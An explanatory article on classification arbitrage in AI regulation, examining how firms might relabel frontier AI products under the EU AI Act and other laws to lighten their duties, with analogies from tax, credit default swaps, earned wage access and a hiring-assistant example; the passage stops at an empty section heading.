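# Classification arbitrage in frontier AI regulation

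## What classification arbitrage is and which legal categories cover frontier AI

Classification arbitrage means choosing or changing the legal category of a product, activity or firm to reduce its legal duties, while what it does stays largely the same. It has a long history in tax, trade and finance. It matters for frontier models, the most capable AI models, because they can do many different jobs and lawmakers have written different rules for different jobs.

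A single AI assistant built on a large language model can answer questions, search the web, mark essays and comment on medical symptoms. In the European Union, the underlying model is a general-purpose AI model, so its maker must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the company offers the assistant to schools for scoring exams, it is a high-risk AI system and will need risk management, event logs and human oversight from December 2027. If the company presents it as an aid to diagnosis, it is a medical device, and the manufacturer must produce clinical evidence and usually obtain a certificate from an outside assessor before selling it. With enough European users, its web search could make it a very large online search engine, and the company would have to give regulators yearly risk assessments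 and independent audits. If the company develops the assistant solely for scientific research, the EU's AI law does not apply to it.

Several of these labels can apply at once. The duties attached to the model still apply when the exam product built on it is high-risk, and diagnostic software can be both a medical device and a high-risk AI system. Firms therefore try to remove one of several labels more often than they choose a single one.

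### Arbitrage, avoidance, evasion and avoision

The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, then at the University of Colorado, defined the wider practice in the article *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer: Regulatory Arbitrage*, parties exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" by restructuring the deal to cut regulatory costs without "unduly altering" its underlying economics. The word "unduly" implies that the restructuring usually does change something. In classification arbitrage, the gap is between a product's function and its regulatory treatment. It occurs at a seam, a boundary between two legal categories where similar things carry different duties.

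The exam-scoring assistant shows how classification arbitrage differs from compliance, evasion and relocation. If the company removes the scoring feature before the high-risk duties begin, that is ordinary compliance, since the law has made a risky function expensive and the company has dropped it. If the company keeps the feature but tells the authorities it does not exist, that is evasion, which breaks the law and usually depends on hiding facts. If the company moves its offices to Singapore and keeps serving the same European schools, it has changed its location but not its product's legal category. It gains little from the move, because the EU's AI law covers foreign providers that sell into the EU and foreign systems whose output people use there. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by a London law firm, traces the rule on output partly to a fear that firms would send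 European data abroad for processing and bring back only the result.

Classification arbitrage in the strict sense would be to keep scoring the essays but describe the product as a general writing helper or a preparatory aid for teachers. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the description is true and on the law's purpose.

Avoidance is the lawful reduction of one's duties. Some scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct between avoidance and evasion, which complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies three tests for avoision: the conduct complies with the letter of the law, it runs against the law's intent in some way, and it makes economic sense, for instance because it costs less than compliance.

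The test of intent is the hardest to apply because the EU's AI law has two declared aims, to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm that moves into a lighter category can often claim to serve the first. For example, the law reduces the duties of companies that publish open-source models, which anyone can use and modify. A company that publishes a model for this reason has done what lawmakers hoped for. Another company might publish its model but leave out the safety classifiers and other tools that nearly everyone would need to use it in Europe, which Yew and colleagues count as avoision. Both companies chose the category to reduce their duties, so classification arbitrage can be either plain avoidance or avoision. It becomes evasion when the label is false.

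### The EU AI Act: systems and models

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. AI systems are machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained network itself, while a system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot with a model inside it. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

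The Act has separate rules for systems and models because of when it was negotiated. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with systems and placed most of the responsibility on their providers, the firms that develop a system and put it on the market under their own name. Deployers, who use a system professionally, had fewer duties. When ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations, lawmakers responded by adding a parallel regime for models, as Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) describe in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE. The Act now assigns separate duties to model providers, system providers and deployers along a chain, but Meyers and colleagues argue that real products are already more complicated than that. Their clearest example is AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse,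 Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones.

The systems track has four levels of risk. The highest level covers prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine of these, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, the generation of intimate images of real people without their consent.

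Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. A system qualifies if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. It also qualifies if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, recruitment and credit scoring.

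Below that, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. Providers must tell users when they are dealing with an AI and put a machine-readable mark on generated content. Most other systems face almost no duties under the Act.

The models track has two levels. Every provider of a general-purpose model has the documentation and copyright duties described above, with some relief for open-source releases. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Only general-purpose models can qualify, so Slaughter and May point out that a specialised model for finding security flaws in critical software, or for biological research, could be very dangerous and still fall outside the systemic-risk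 rules.

The AI Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The transparency rules and the main enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start the same day, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in June, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. The delay was partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance. The European Parliament note dates the first such standard to October 2026.

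As of December 2026, no company has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. Companies can benefit from putting a product on the market before the requirements take effect, because a high-risk system already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified that if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later units of the same type and model share the exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

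### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protects whistleblowers, and obliges developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes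 it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers; the audits begin in 2028. All three laws apply to the developer and its model, so calling the assistant a tutor or a search engine does not change a firm's obligations. Those depend on whether the model counts as a frontier model, whether the firm counts as its developer, and how much the firm earns.

### Who decides the category

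The table compares these regimes with the Medical Devices Regulation and the Digital Services Act (which governs online platforms and search engines), the two other EU laws that could cover the assistant.

| Regime and what triggers its duties | Who bears them | Who supervises | Who decides the category first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model: placing on the EU market a model that can do a wide range of tasks | Model provider | AI Office of the European Commission | The provider |
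| AI Act, systemic-risk model: high-impact capabilities, presumed above a compute threshold | Model provider | AI Office | The provider, by notifying the Commission; the Commission can also designate |
| AI Act, high-risk system: a use in Annex III, or a safety role in a product under Annex I | Mainly the system provider, partly the deployer | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | The provider |
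| AI Act, transparency duties: a system that talks to people or generates content | Provider and deployer | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems | The provider or deployer |
| Medical Devices Regulation: a medical purpose | Manufacturer | National authorities, with outside assessors for most diagnostic software | The manufacturer |
| Digital Services Act: a search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Search engine provider | European Commission | The Commission, using the provider's count of its users |
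| Frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois: developing a frontier model, with heavier duties for large firms | Developer | State authorities; in Illinois also independent auditors from 2028 | The developer |

In nearly every row the firm classifies itself. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, for example, a system whose use appears in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. This can apply when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. For other systems, the provider decides whether one of the four conditions is met. It must document its reasoning before the product goes on the market, register the system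 in an EU database, and give the reasoning to national authorities on request. The Omnibus kept the database but removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the entry, so officials now have to request the reasons.

Much of a system's classification depends on its intended purpose. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, explains that this is the purpose the provider gives in its own instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council wrote in 2026 that a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider says it is for.

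Self-classification is not improper in itself. Tax returns work the same way, and no authority could examine every piece of software before its release. But it lets the firm decide first, and a regulator who disagrees has to notice the product, obtain the file and make the case. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission takes the decisive step, since the special duties of a very large search engine begin only after the Commission designates it.

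Reclassifying an AI system can also change which authority supervises it. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office alone oversees systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, except for products under Annex I. A frontier developer that sells its assistant as a medical device rather than a general chatbot therefore answers to national authorities instead of the AI Office.

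### Three places to look for avoision

Yew and colleagues sort the moves a firm could make under the AI Act into three tiers, according to how much of the law the firm escapes. In the first tier, the firm tries to leave the law's scope. In the second, it stays in scope but claims an exemption. In the third, it accepts that the law applies and aims for a category with lighter duties. They cite precedents from other fields for each tier.

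Seed producers set the precedent for arbitrage over a law's scope. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain crops with similar qualities that did not count as genetically modified. Yew and colleagues expect firms to try to present AI as something else under the AI Act. A firm might place a human reviewer between the model and the outcome and argue that the system has no real autonomy, or wrap the model in conventional rule-based software, a move they call "reverse AI washing".

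Both arguments look weak for frontier models. The Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, so a system that only advises a person is still covered. Slaughter and May think any system that uses a large language model will almost certainly meet the definition, and the uncertainty they describe is about older statistical and decision-support tools.

Yew and colleagues also place in this tier attempts to keep the AI outside Europe while still doing business there. In one of their examples, AI models abroad tag a video by its speech, images and sound. A rule-based program, also abroad, merges the tags into a single label, and only that label reaches European users. The firm could then argue that nobody in the EU uses the output of an AI system. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, explicitly mention preventing this kind of circumvention, and a comparable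 argument has already failed once in an American court. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to processing on its remote servers, but the judge refused to dismiss the case because the photographs came from Illinois residents and had been uploaded there.

The precedents for exemptions are mixed. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exception in the international whaling rules. In the United States, several defendants in patent cases claimed an experimental-use exemption while pursuing revenue, and lost. The AI Act has exemptions for research and for open-source releases. The open-source exemption is limited at the frontier because it excludes systemic-risk models and high-risk systems.

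The last tier is categories. Yew and colleagues cite Chrysler, which designed a small 2001 car to count as a light truck so that it would face less demanding environmental rules than a passenger car. The AI Act offers similar choices between system and model, between levels of risk, and between roles such as provider and deployer. In their main example, again from education, a company with a product for schools could present it as a general-purpose model that happens to have educational uses, and so face the duties of a model provider instead of those for a high-risk system. This tier matters most for frontier developers, who can hardly deny that they make AI and often cannot use the exemptions.

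The taxonomy describes what firms could do. Yew and colleagues state that they found little documented avoision under the AI Act and reasoned from other fields, some of them outside the EU. Most of the AI examples are predictions, unlike the seed, whale and car cases, which happened. The lack of cases under the Act is weak evidence either way, because the paper was published in June 2025, before the duties on general-purpose models applied, and the high-risk duties that would give firms the strongest reason to relabel a system are still a year away.

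## How a firm weighs one legal label against another

A firm that can plausibly give its product either of two legal labels will usually compare what each would cost. For each label, it adds up the cost of complying with its duties, the cost of restructuring the product or its contracts to fit, and the commercial value lost through restructuring. It then adds the risk of reclassification, which is the chance that a regulator or court moves the product to the label with heavier duties, multiplied by the penalty. If the firm cares only about money, it picks the label with the lower total.

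Take an invented example. An AI company sells software to schools. Under the heavier label, its duties will cost $40 million over the life of the product, with no restructuring and no risk of reclassification. Under a lighter label, the duties cost $8 million, but the company must spend $10 million on restructuring and loses $5 million in sales because it can no longer advertise the most valuable use. The lighter label therefore costs $23 million before any penalty, $17 million less than full compliance. If the penalty is $100 million and p is the chance of reclassification, relabelling pays when

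23 + 100p < 40,

which means when p is below 17%.

The chance of being penalised for a label can be much smaller than the chance that the label is wrong, because a regulator must first notice the product, then open a case and win it. Suppose a firm expects a 30% chance of a case and a 50% chance of losing it. The chance of a penalty is then 15%, so relabelling can be profitable even if the firm's own lawyers think the label would fail in court half the time. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, writes that firms face less than the full penalty because regulators miss things, have limited money for cases and run into procedural obstacles, and because few disputes reach a judge. He cites an estimate by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that American penalties for foreign bribery would have to be about 22 times higher to make bribery unprofitable. Bribery is evasion rather than arbitrage,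 but the firm weighs the expected penalty against the gain in the same way.

The 17% threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change to the example | Relabelling pays if the chance of reclassification is below |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| The penalty comes three years later, and the firm discounts future costs at 10% a year | 23% |
| The lighter label allows an earlier launch, worth $10 million | 27% |
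| Reclassification also drives away customers worth $50 million | 11% |
| Customers dislike the relabelling itself, and the firm loses another $10 million whatever the regulator does | 7% |
| After reclassification, the firm must pay for the full $40 million of duties as well as the penalty | 12% |

A delayed ruling helps the firm because a $100 million fine due in three years is worth only about $75 million today. This advantage shrinks if the fine grows with the length of the breach. An early launch helps more, provided the firm keeps the customers it won even if it loses the case.

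The firm counts certain costs in full but weights penalties by their likelihood. Adding $10 million to the penalty lowers the threshold from 17% to about 15%, but adding $10 million to the cost of restructuring lowers it to 7%. A lawmaker can therefore deter relabelling more by raising its cost than by raising the fine by the same amount. Small fines may not deter it at all. A penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation of New York's frontier AI law, would not deter this company even if reclassification were certain.

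### When a lighter label is available

A firm has reason to compare legal labels only if the law treats similar things differently. Fleischer's Texas Law Review article on regulatory arbitrage describes three kinds of legal inconsistency that make it possible.

Two bodies of law may treat the same transaction differently. When the private equity firm Blackstone sold units to the public in 2007, it classed most of its income as passive investment income, which let it keep being taxed as a partnership. For securities law, it presented itself as an active asset manager, which kept it outside the rules for investment companies.

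A single body of law may also treat two deals differently even when they produce the same cash flows. Foreign investors owed a 30% withholding tax on dividends from American shares. Instead of holding the shares, some signed a swap with a bank that paid them the equivalent of the dividends and any rise in the share price. These payments were not legally dividends, so the tax did not apply.

Finally, the law may treat the same deal differently before and after a deadline, which lets people choose when to make it. The AI Act, for example, exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties begin.

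A firm gains little from an inconsistency unless the two options are close substitutes. Fleischer distinguishes economic substitutes, which pay nearly the same amount, from strategic ones, which give nearly the same control, information and other advantages. The swap involved a bank fee and the risk that the bank would fail, but for many investors the tax saving outweighed both. It usually carried no votes, however, so it did not suit an investor who wanted to influence the company. How much value a product loses under a new label also depends on the customer. A teacher who wants a second opinion on an essay may not care whether the software is officially a marking tool, but an examination board that has to defend its grades on appeal probably will.

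### What holds firms back

Even when a close substitute exists, Fleischer identifies five constraints that can stop a firm from using it: legal, business, professional, ethical and political.

Legal constraints are rules written to defeat avoidance. Some raise the chance of reclassification, while others make restructuring more burdensome. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American doctors and lawyers bought shares in ventures such as alpaca farms and set the paper losses against their other income. Congress then restricted the use of such losses by investors who took no active part in the business. The shelter lost much of its appeal because busy doctors did not want to spend ten hours a month on an alpaca farm.

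Business constraints are the ordinary costs of making and monitoring deals. Complicated structures confuse shareholders and let managers hide other things. Michelle Hanlon and Joel Slemrod, whose work Fleischer cites, found that share prices fell on news of a company's involvement in tax shelters. The falls were smaller at well-governed firms and larger at retailers. Complexity also limits how many schemes a company can run at once. The energy company Enron had more than 3,000 off-balance-sheet arrangements when it collapsed, and its own executives could no longer understand the whole structure. But investors took years to lose confidence in Enron, and Fleischer concedes that shareholders worry less about opacity than theory predicts.

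Professional constraints come from law firms' wish to protect their reputations, and ethical constraints from the consciences of individual lawyers. Fleischer thought both had become "almost trivial" by 2010, partly because clients spread their work over many firms and could shop for the opinion they wanted. His evidence is thin, since he interviewed only about a dozen lawyers, all at top New York firms and all known to him already. All of them acknowledged pressure to take a favourable view, but none admitted to having acted improperly.

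Political constraints concern a company's relations with officials. The treatment of a new kind of deal is often negotiable, and well-connected firms get a better hearing from agency lawyers and congressional staff. A firm that depends on officials' goodwill also has more to lose by annoying them. This could matter to a frontier AI developer in Europe, which has to deal with the AI Office about its models for years, whatever legal label it gives any single product.

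Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, adds public approval, which business scholars call a social licence. Her main case is the ride-hailing company Uber, which kept its costs down by classing drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. In 2017, after a run of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. Uber won it back on appeal the next year, but for a shorter term than normal and after agreeing to more oversight. In 2018, New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about 23% on average, which removed part of the gain from classing them as contractors.

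London's authority refused Uber a licence because of a software tool that Uber had used elsewhere to evade enforcement and failings with implications for public safety, not because of how Uber classified its drivers. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about relabelling than it first appears. New York's pay rule is more relevant because it directly reduced the value of the label. Pollman also notes that the public can only react to arbitrage it can see. Under the AI Act, for instance, a provider has to show its full assessment of why a system is not high-risk only to authorities that ask for it.

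Her other constraint is that laws come in bundles. A company may be able to escape one rule only by giving up other laws, investors, skilled staff or customers that it values. Her 2019 summary of the paper for the University of Oxford's law blogs gives the example of California, where firms accept high costs in return for the state's mix of laws and resources. In the cost comparison, what the company gives up counts as lost commercial value, which can far exceed the saving on duties.

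### Two prices for the same thing

In financial arbitrage, traders who find the same asset at two prices buy at the lower price and sell at the higher until the gap closes. Partnoy argues that regulatory arbitrage leaves the gap open. In one of his examples, a financial institution holds a $100 share and must set aside capital against it, which costs 1% of the share's value. It could instead hold a derivative, a contract that gives it the same gains and losses, at a capital cost of 0.5%. The total cost is $101 for the share and $100.50 for the derivative. Trading cannot remove the 50-cent difference, because the rule creates it. The gap lasts until the regulator raises the derivative's charge to match the share's or lowers the share's charge to match the derivative's.

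If every firm could switch freely, the expensive version would disappear and only one price would be left. Partnoy argues that some stay because firms and customers differ in whether they consider avoidance moral, how likely they think a penalty is, and how much they know about the alternatives. In the schools example, a rival that accepts the heavier label would have a cost disadvantage of up to $17 million as long as the two categories carry different duties. Competition would push it to relabel too, but would not correct the difference between the categories.

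Partnoy also objects to Fleischer's description of arbitrage as "perfectly legal". When a firm tries a new structure, usually no regulator or judge has ruled on it yet, so the firm is betting on how they will rule. Enron's managers defended their accounting by saying they expected regulators to accept it, and what had begun as arbitrage turned out to be fraud. Partnoy would ask what a reasonable innovator at the time would have expected the authorities to decide.

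The cost comparison doesn't account for why a firm's risk of reclassification is low. One firm may face a 15% chance because its legal argument is strong, and another because the regulator is unlikely to look. The comparison gives both the same answer, but only the first firm reasonably believes its label is right.

The comparison also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Partnoy points out that the people who design these schemes may collect a bonus from the saving while the firm bears the penalty, and they will then accept risks that are bad for the firm. Others may refuse a profitable scheme because they find it distasteful.

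### Evidence from mortgages and bank capital

Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru (2018) tried to measure how much business moves when one category becomes more expensive. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, they studied American home loans using lenders' federal disclosure filings and data on individual loans. The "shadow banks" of the title are lenders that do not take deposits and so escape much banking regulation. Their share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

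The economists compared places where banks' regulatory burden, such as capital requirements, rose more with places where it rose less. Banks lent less where the burden had grown more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. The economists then used a model of the mortgage market to attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology, mainly online lending. Partnoy, citing a 2017 draft, gives regulation's share as more than half.

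This is good evidence that a difference in duties can move a large market within a few years. It is weaker evidence about relabelling, because banks mostly withdrew rather than turning themselves into shadow banks, and other companies took over the business. Mortgages are also unusually easy to substitute, since a borrower needs the same sum of money whoever lends it. The 60% is an estimate from a model of one market, so it can't be used to predict what share of AI products would move. The technology share is a useful warning that if products in a lightly regulated AI category grow quickly, it may be partly because they are better.

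A similar study of the AI Act's high-risk duties would have to wait until those duties apply. It would also need a different basis for comparison, because the mortgage study relied on differences between places, while the Act sets the same duties across the EU.

Banks' use of trust-preferred securities is a closer parallel to a firm relabelling its own product. These securities counted as debt for tax purposes but as capital for bank regulators. According to Partnoy, Nicole Boyson, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks constrained by the capital rules used them more than other banks did. The cost comparison predicts this, because the constrained banks had the most to gain.

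### Whether arbitrage is ever useful

Defenders of arbitrage argue, in part, that it exposes bad rules, because firms that spend heavily to avoid a duty reveal that it is expensive. Arbitrage can also let new products start before the law catches up. Partnoy's example is the exchange-traded fund, an investment fund whose shares trade all day like those of a company. It grew partly because the rules for ordinary mutual funds were costly, including a requirement to price them at the end of the day. If those rules were inefficient, investors gained from the alternative. Fleischer agrees that the best amount of arbitrage "is not zero", since some regulation exists to protect an industry from competitors. Some scholars also distrust the usual remedy of making rules uniform. Nabilou (2017), writing about hedge funds, argues that harmonisation could amplify risks to the financial system.

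The signal is less informative than this defence suggests. If the company in the example relabels its software, lawmakers learn that the heavier duties cost it more than the alternative, but not how many students those duties would have protected from unfair marks. Firms will try to avoid a rule that costs them $40 million whether the rule is good or bad.

A firm's savings may also be someone else's loss. In Fleischer's account, restructuring a deal to cut regulatory costs moves value from the government to the private parties without creating any. Where a rule protects customers, the loss may fall on them. American financial advisers can often choose between federal regulation and laxer oversight by state insurance regulators. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson identified thousands of advisers who left the federal regime after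 committing serious misconduct. These advisers' later clients had less protection against further misconduct.

Large companies also gain more from arbitrage than small ones. Fleischer argues that it makes large parts of antitrust, banking, securities and tax law effectively optional for sophisticated clients, while start-ups and family businesses bear the full cost. In the example, restructuring costs $10 million in legal and engineering work, and a small company may face much of the same cost. If its full duties would cost only $12 million, relabelling saves it almost nothing, so only the large company moves to the lighter regime.

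However, size is not always an advantage. Uber was a young company when it built its business on the classification of its drivers. Nabilou argues that hedge funds are more likely than mainstream financial institutions to engage in arbitrage, partly because the practice does less damage to their reputations. A little-known AI company with one product might likewise take a risk that a frontier developer would refuse, even if the developer has better lawyers.

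## Stating a different purpose for the same function

Many laws classify a product by its purpose, and the seller usually writes the description of that purpose. A seller can therefore move a product into a lighter category by rewriting a contract, a label or an advertisement, while customers keep using it the same way. This is often the cheapest way to relabel, because the engineers may not have to change anything. The main drawback is that the seller can no longer advertise the use it has disclaimed.

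### Credit default swaps and insurance

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower fails to repay its debts. Suppose a bank has lent a company $10 million. The bank pays the seller of a swap $100,000 a year, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the bank's loss on the loan. For the bank, the swap works like insurance. But a hedge fund that has never lent the company anything can buy the same contract as a bet that the company will default. Traders call the bank's swap "covered" and the hedge fund's "naked".

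Selling insurance without authorisation is a crime in Britain, so the legal category of these contracts mattered a great deal to the banks that sold them. In 1997 the banks' trade association, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, sponsored an opinion from the barrister Robin Potts. According to Juurikkala's *Credit Default Swaps and Insurance* (2011), Potts argued that insurance compensates the buyer for a loss, whereas a swap pays when the borrower defaults, whether or not the buyer has lost anything. He also argued that the buyer of a swap doesn't need an insurable interest, meaning a stake in the thing insured. Potts accepted that some swaps had much the same economic effect as insurance but thought this unlikely to decide their legal category. He recommended that standard contracts include a clause denying any intention to insure.

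A private legal opinion does not bind courts, but traders relied on this one. A representative of the association later told researchers that without it "there would have been no market at all", because banks cannot sell insurance. The face value of credit derivatives, most of them default swaps, grew from about $180 billion in 1996 to $57 trillion in mid-2008, although bank capital rules also encouraged the growth.

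Juurikkala thinks Potts was wrong about many swaps. Life insurance pays a fixed sum without any calculation of loss, so compensation for loss cannot be essential to insurance. An insurance contract without an insurable interest is invalid, but it is still an insurance contract. English courts also look at the substance of a contract, so a clause denying an intention to insure would matter little. Some dealers used "transformer" companies, which sold a swap and then bought ordinary credit insurance on terms that could match the swap's. If Potts was right, two contracts covering the same risk on the same terms fell under entirely different rules.

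No English court had settled the question when Juurikkala wrote. The criticism is strongest for covered swaps, because a naked swap does not protect its buyer against any loss and can fairly be called a derivative.

In 2000, New York's insurance regulator took the same view as Potts. Eric Dinallo, who later headed the regulator, complained that it had been answering "a very carefully crafted question" that left out covered swaps. Also in 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which kept most swaps between large financial firms outside federal regulation.

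The insurance group AIG sold swaps on mortgage securities through a subsidiary that was not an insurer and did not have to hold reserves against claims. When the securities lost value in 2008, the contracts required AIG to hand over more collateral than it could raise. It recorded losses of about $28.6 billion on these swaps that year, and the US government committed more than $180 billion to rescue the group.

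The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crisis, partly blamed the legal category. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reports its findings that deregulation had barred states from regulating AIG's swaps and that insurance rules would have forced the company to hold adequate reserves. Only the commission's six Democratic members supported its conclusions, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). The commission also recorded significant losses from AIG's lending of securities, so reserves against the swaps might not have saved the company.

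New York evidently believed it still had some power over the contracts, because in September 2008 it announced that it would regulate some swaps as insurance from the following January. Willkie's *New York State Insurance Department to Regulate Certain Credit Default Swaps* (2008) explains that the test would be whether the buyer had a "material interest" in the underlying debt. Two months later the state shelved the plan while it waited for Congress to act. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress confirmed the sellers' label by declaring that swaps were not insurance, but it also created new federal rules that increased the duties attached to swaps.

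### Earned wage access and credit

Earned wage access lets workers draw part of the pay they have earned before payday. The provider advances the money and recovers it when the employer pays wages. Providers sell this as early pay, not a loan, because the worker has already earned the money. Many charge for an instant transfer or ask for a tip. A $3 fee on a $100 advance for ten days equals an annual interest rate of about 110%, close to the average in a 2024 US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study of programmes run through employers. If the advance counts as credit, federal law requires the provider to disclose that rate, and state lending laws may cap it.

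The Bureau has changed its position twice. In 2020 it advised that certain employer-based programmes that cost workers nothing were not credit. In 2024 it proposed to treat the advances as credit and to count many tips and transfer fees as part of the price. In December 2025 it withdrew that proposal and issued an opinion that an advance is not credit under federal lending law if it meets four conditions. The advance cannot exceed the wages already earned, the provider must recover it through the payroll process, the provider can have no claim against the worker if the deduction falls short, and the provider cannot assess the worker's credit risk. These conditions concern how the product works, so a provider cannot meet them merely by calling the product "early pay", but they do not limit what the provider charges.

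The federal opinion does not settle state law. Nevada passed a statute in 2023 that licenses providers and declares that their advances are not loans, and several other states followed. California's financial regulator has treated the advances as loans since February 2025 and counts tips and optional fees as charges. In April 2025, New York's attorney general sued two providers, DailyPay and MoneyLion, alleging that they made illegal high-interest loans. An advance from almost the same app can therefore be classified as a loan in California but not in Nevada.

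### A hiring assistant under the EU AI Act

The AI Act also relies on the seller's description, because the provider states the intended purpose that can make a system high-risk. Suppose a company sells an AI assistant to personnel departments, and a manager uploads 200 CVs and asks for the ten best candidates. If the company sells the assistant for choosing candidates, it is high-risk, because Annex III covers the recruitment and selection of people. The manager can still make this request if the company sells the same assistant for summarising documents and drafting emails.

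The company could try to avoid the high-risk duties either by admitting that hiring is a purpose and claiming an exemption under Article 6(3), or by denying that hiring is a purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address both arguments.

The exemption is hard to claim for this assistant. The European Commission reads its four conditions narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task and could be exempt. A tool that scores or ranks applications, or marks them as "useful" or "less useful", probably goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A tool that performs a preparatory task can give a human assessor general information, such as the relevant legal rules, but cannot recommend an outcome for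 a particular case. Our manager's list of ten names is a recommendation about particular people.

The company cannot solve the problem by having a human make the final choice. The European Commission considers that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, although it can help to show that the system's own task is minor. The exception for profiling is a stronger barrier to the exemption, because profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. One of the Commission's practical examples is a system that matches jobseekers with vacancies, which it says cannot be exempt because the recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

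If a provider claims the exemption anyway, national authorities can re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk duties. The EU database helps authorities find these systems because providers must register even exempt ones. The Commission had proposed dropping that requirement for exempt systems. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability, and lawmakers kept the requirement.

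The company's better argument is that hiring is not an intended purpose. The draft guidelines make this argument harder for providers of general-purpose assistants. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them, for instance in an advertisement that shows a recruiter ranking CVs.

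*How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a CEE Legal Matters article by the MLex journalist Luca Bertuzzi, reports that even before the draft appeared, some providers of general-purpose systems had begun adding licence terms that forbid high-risk uses. These restrictions may be honest limits on a product that the provider considers unsuitable for hiring. They become avoision if the provider expects customers to ignore them and profits when they do.

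The draft still leaves a loophole for a careful company. It requires providers to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all their materials, but does not expressly require them to block the excluded uses. A company could remove mentions of hiring from its advertisements, examples and contracts but leave the ranking function intact. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept this. The company would at least lose some sales, since it could no longer tell recruiters what the assistant can do for them.

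The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page, took comments until 23 July. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting a final version.

### Health chatbots and general wellness

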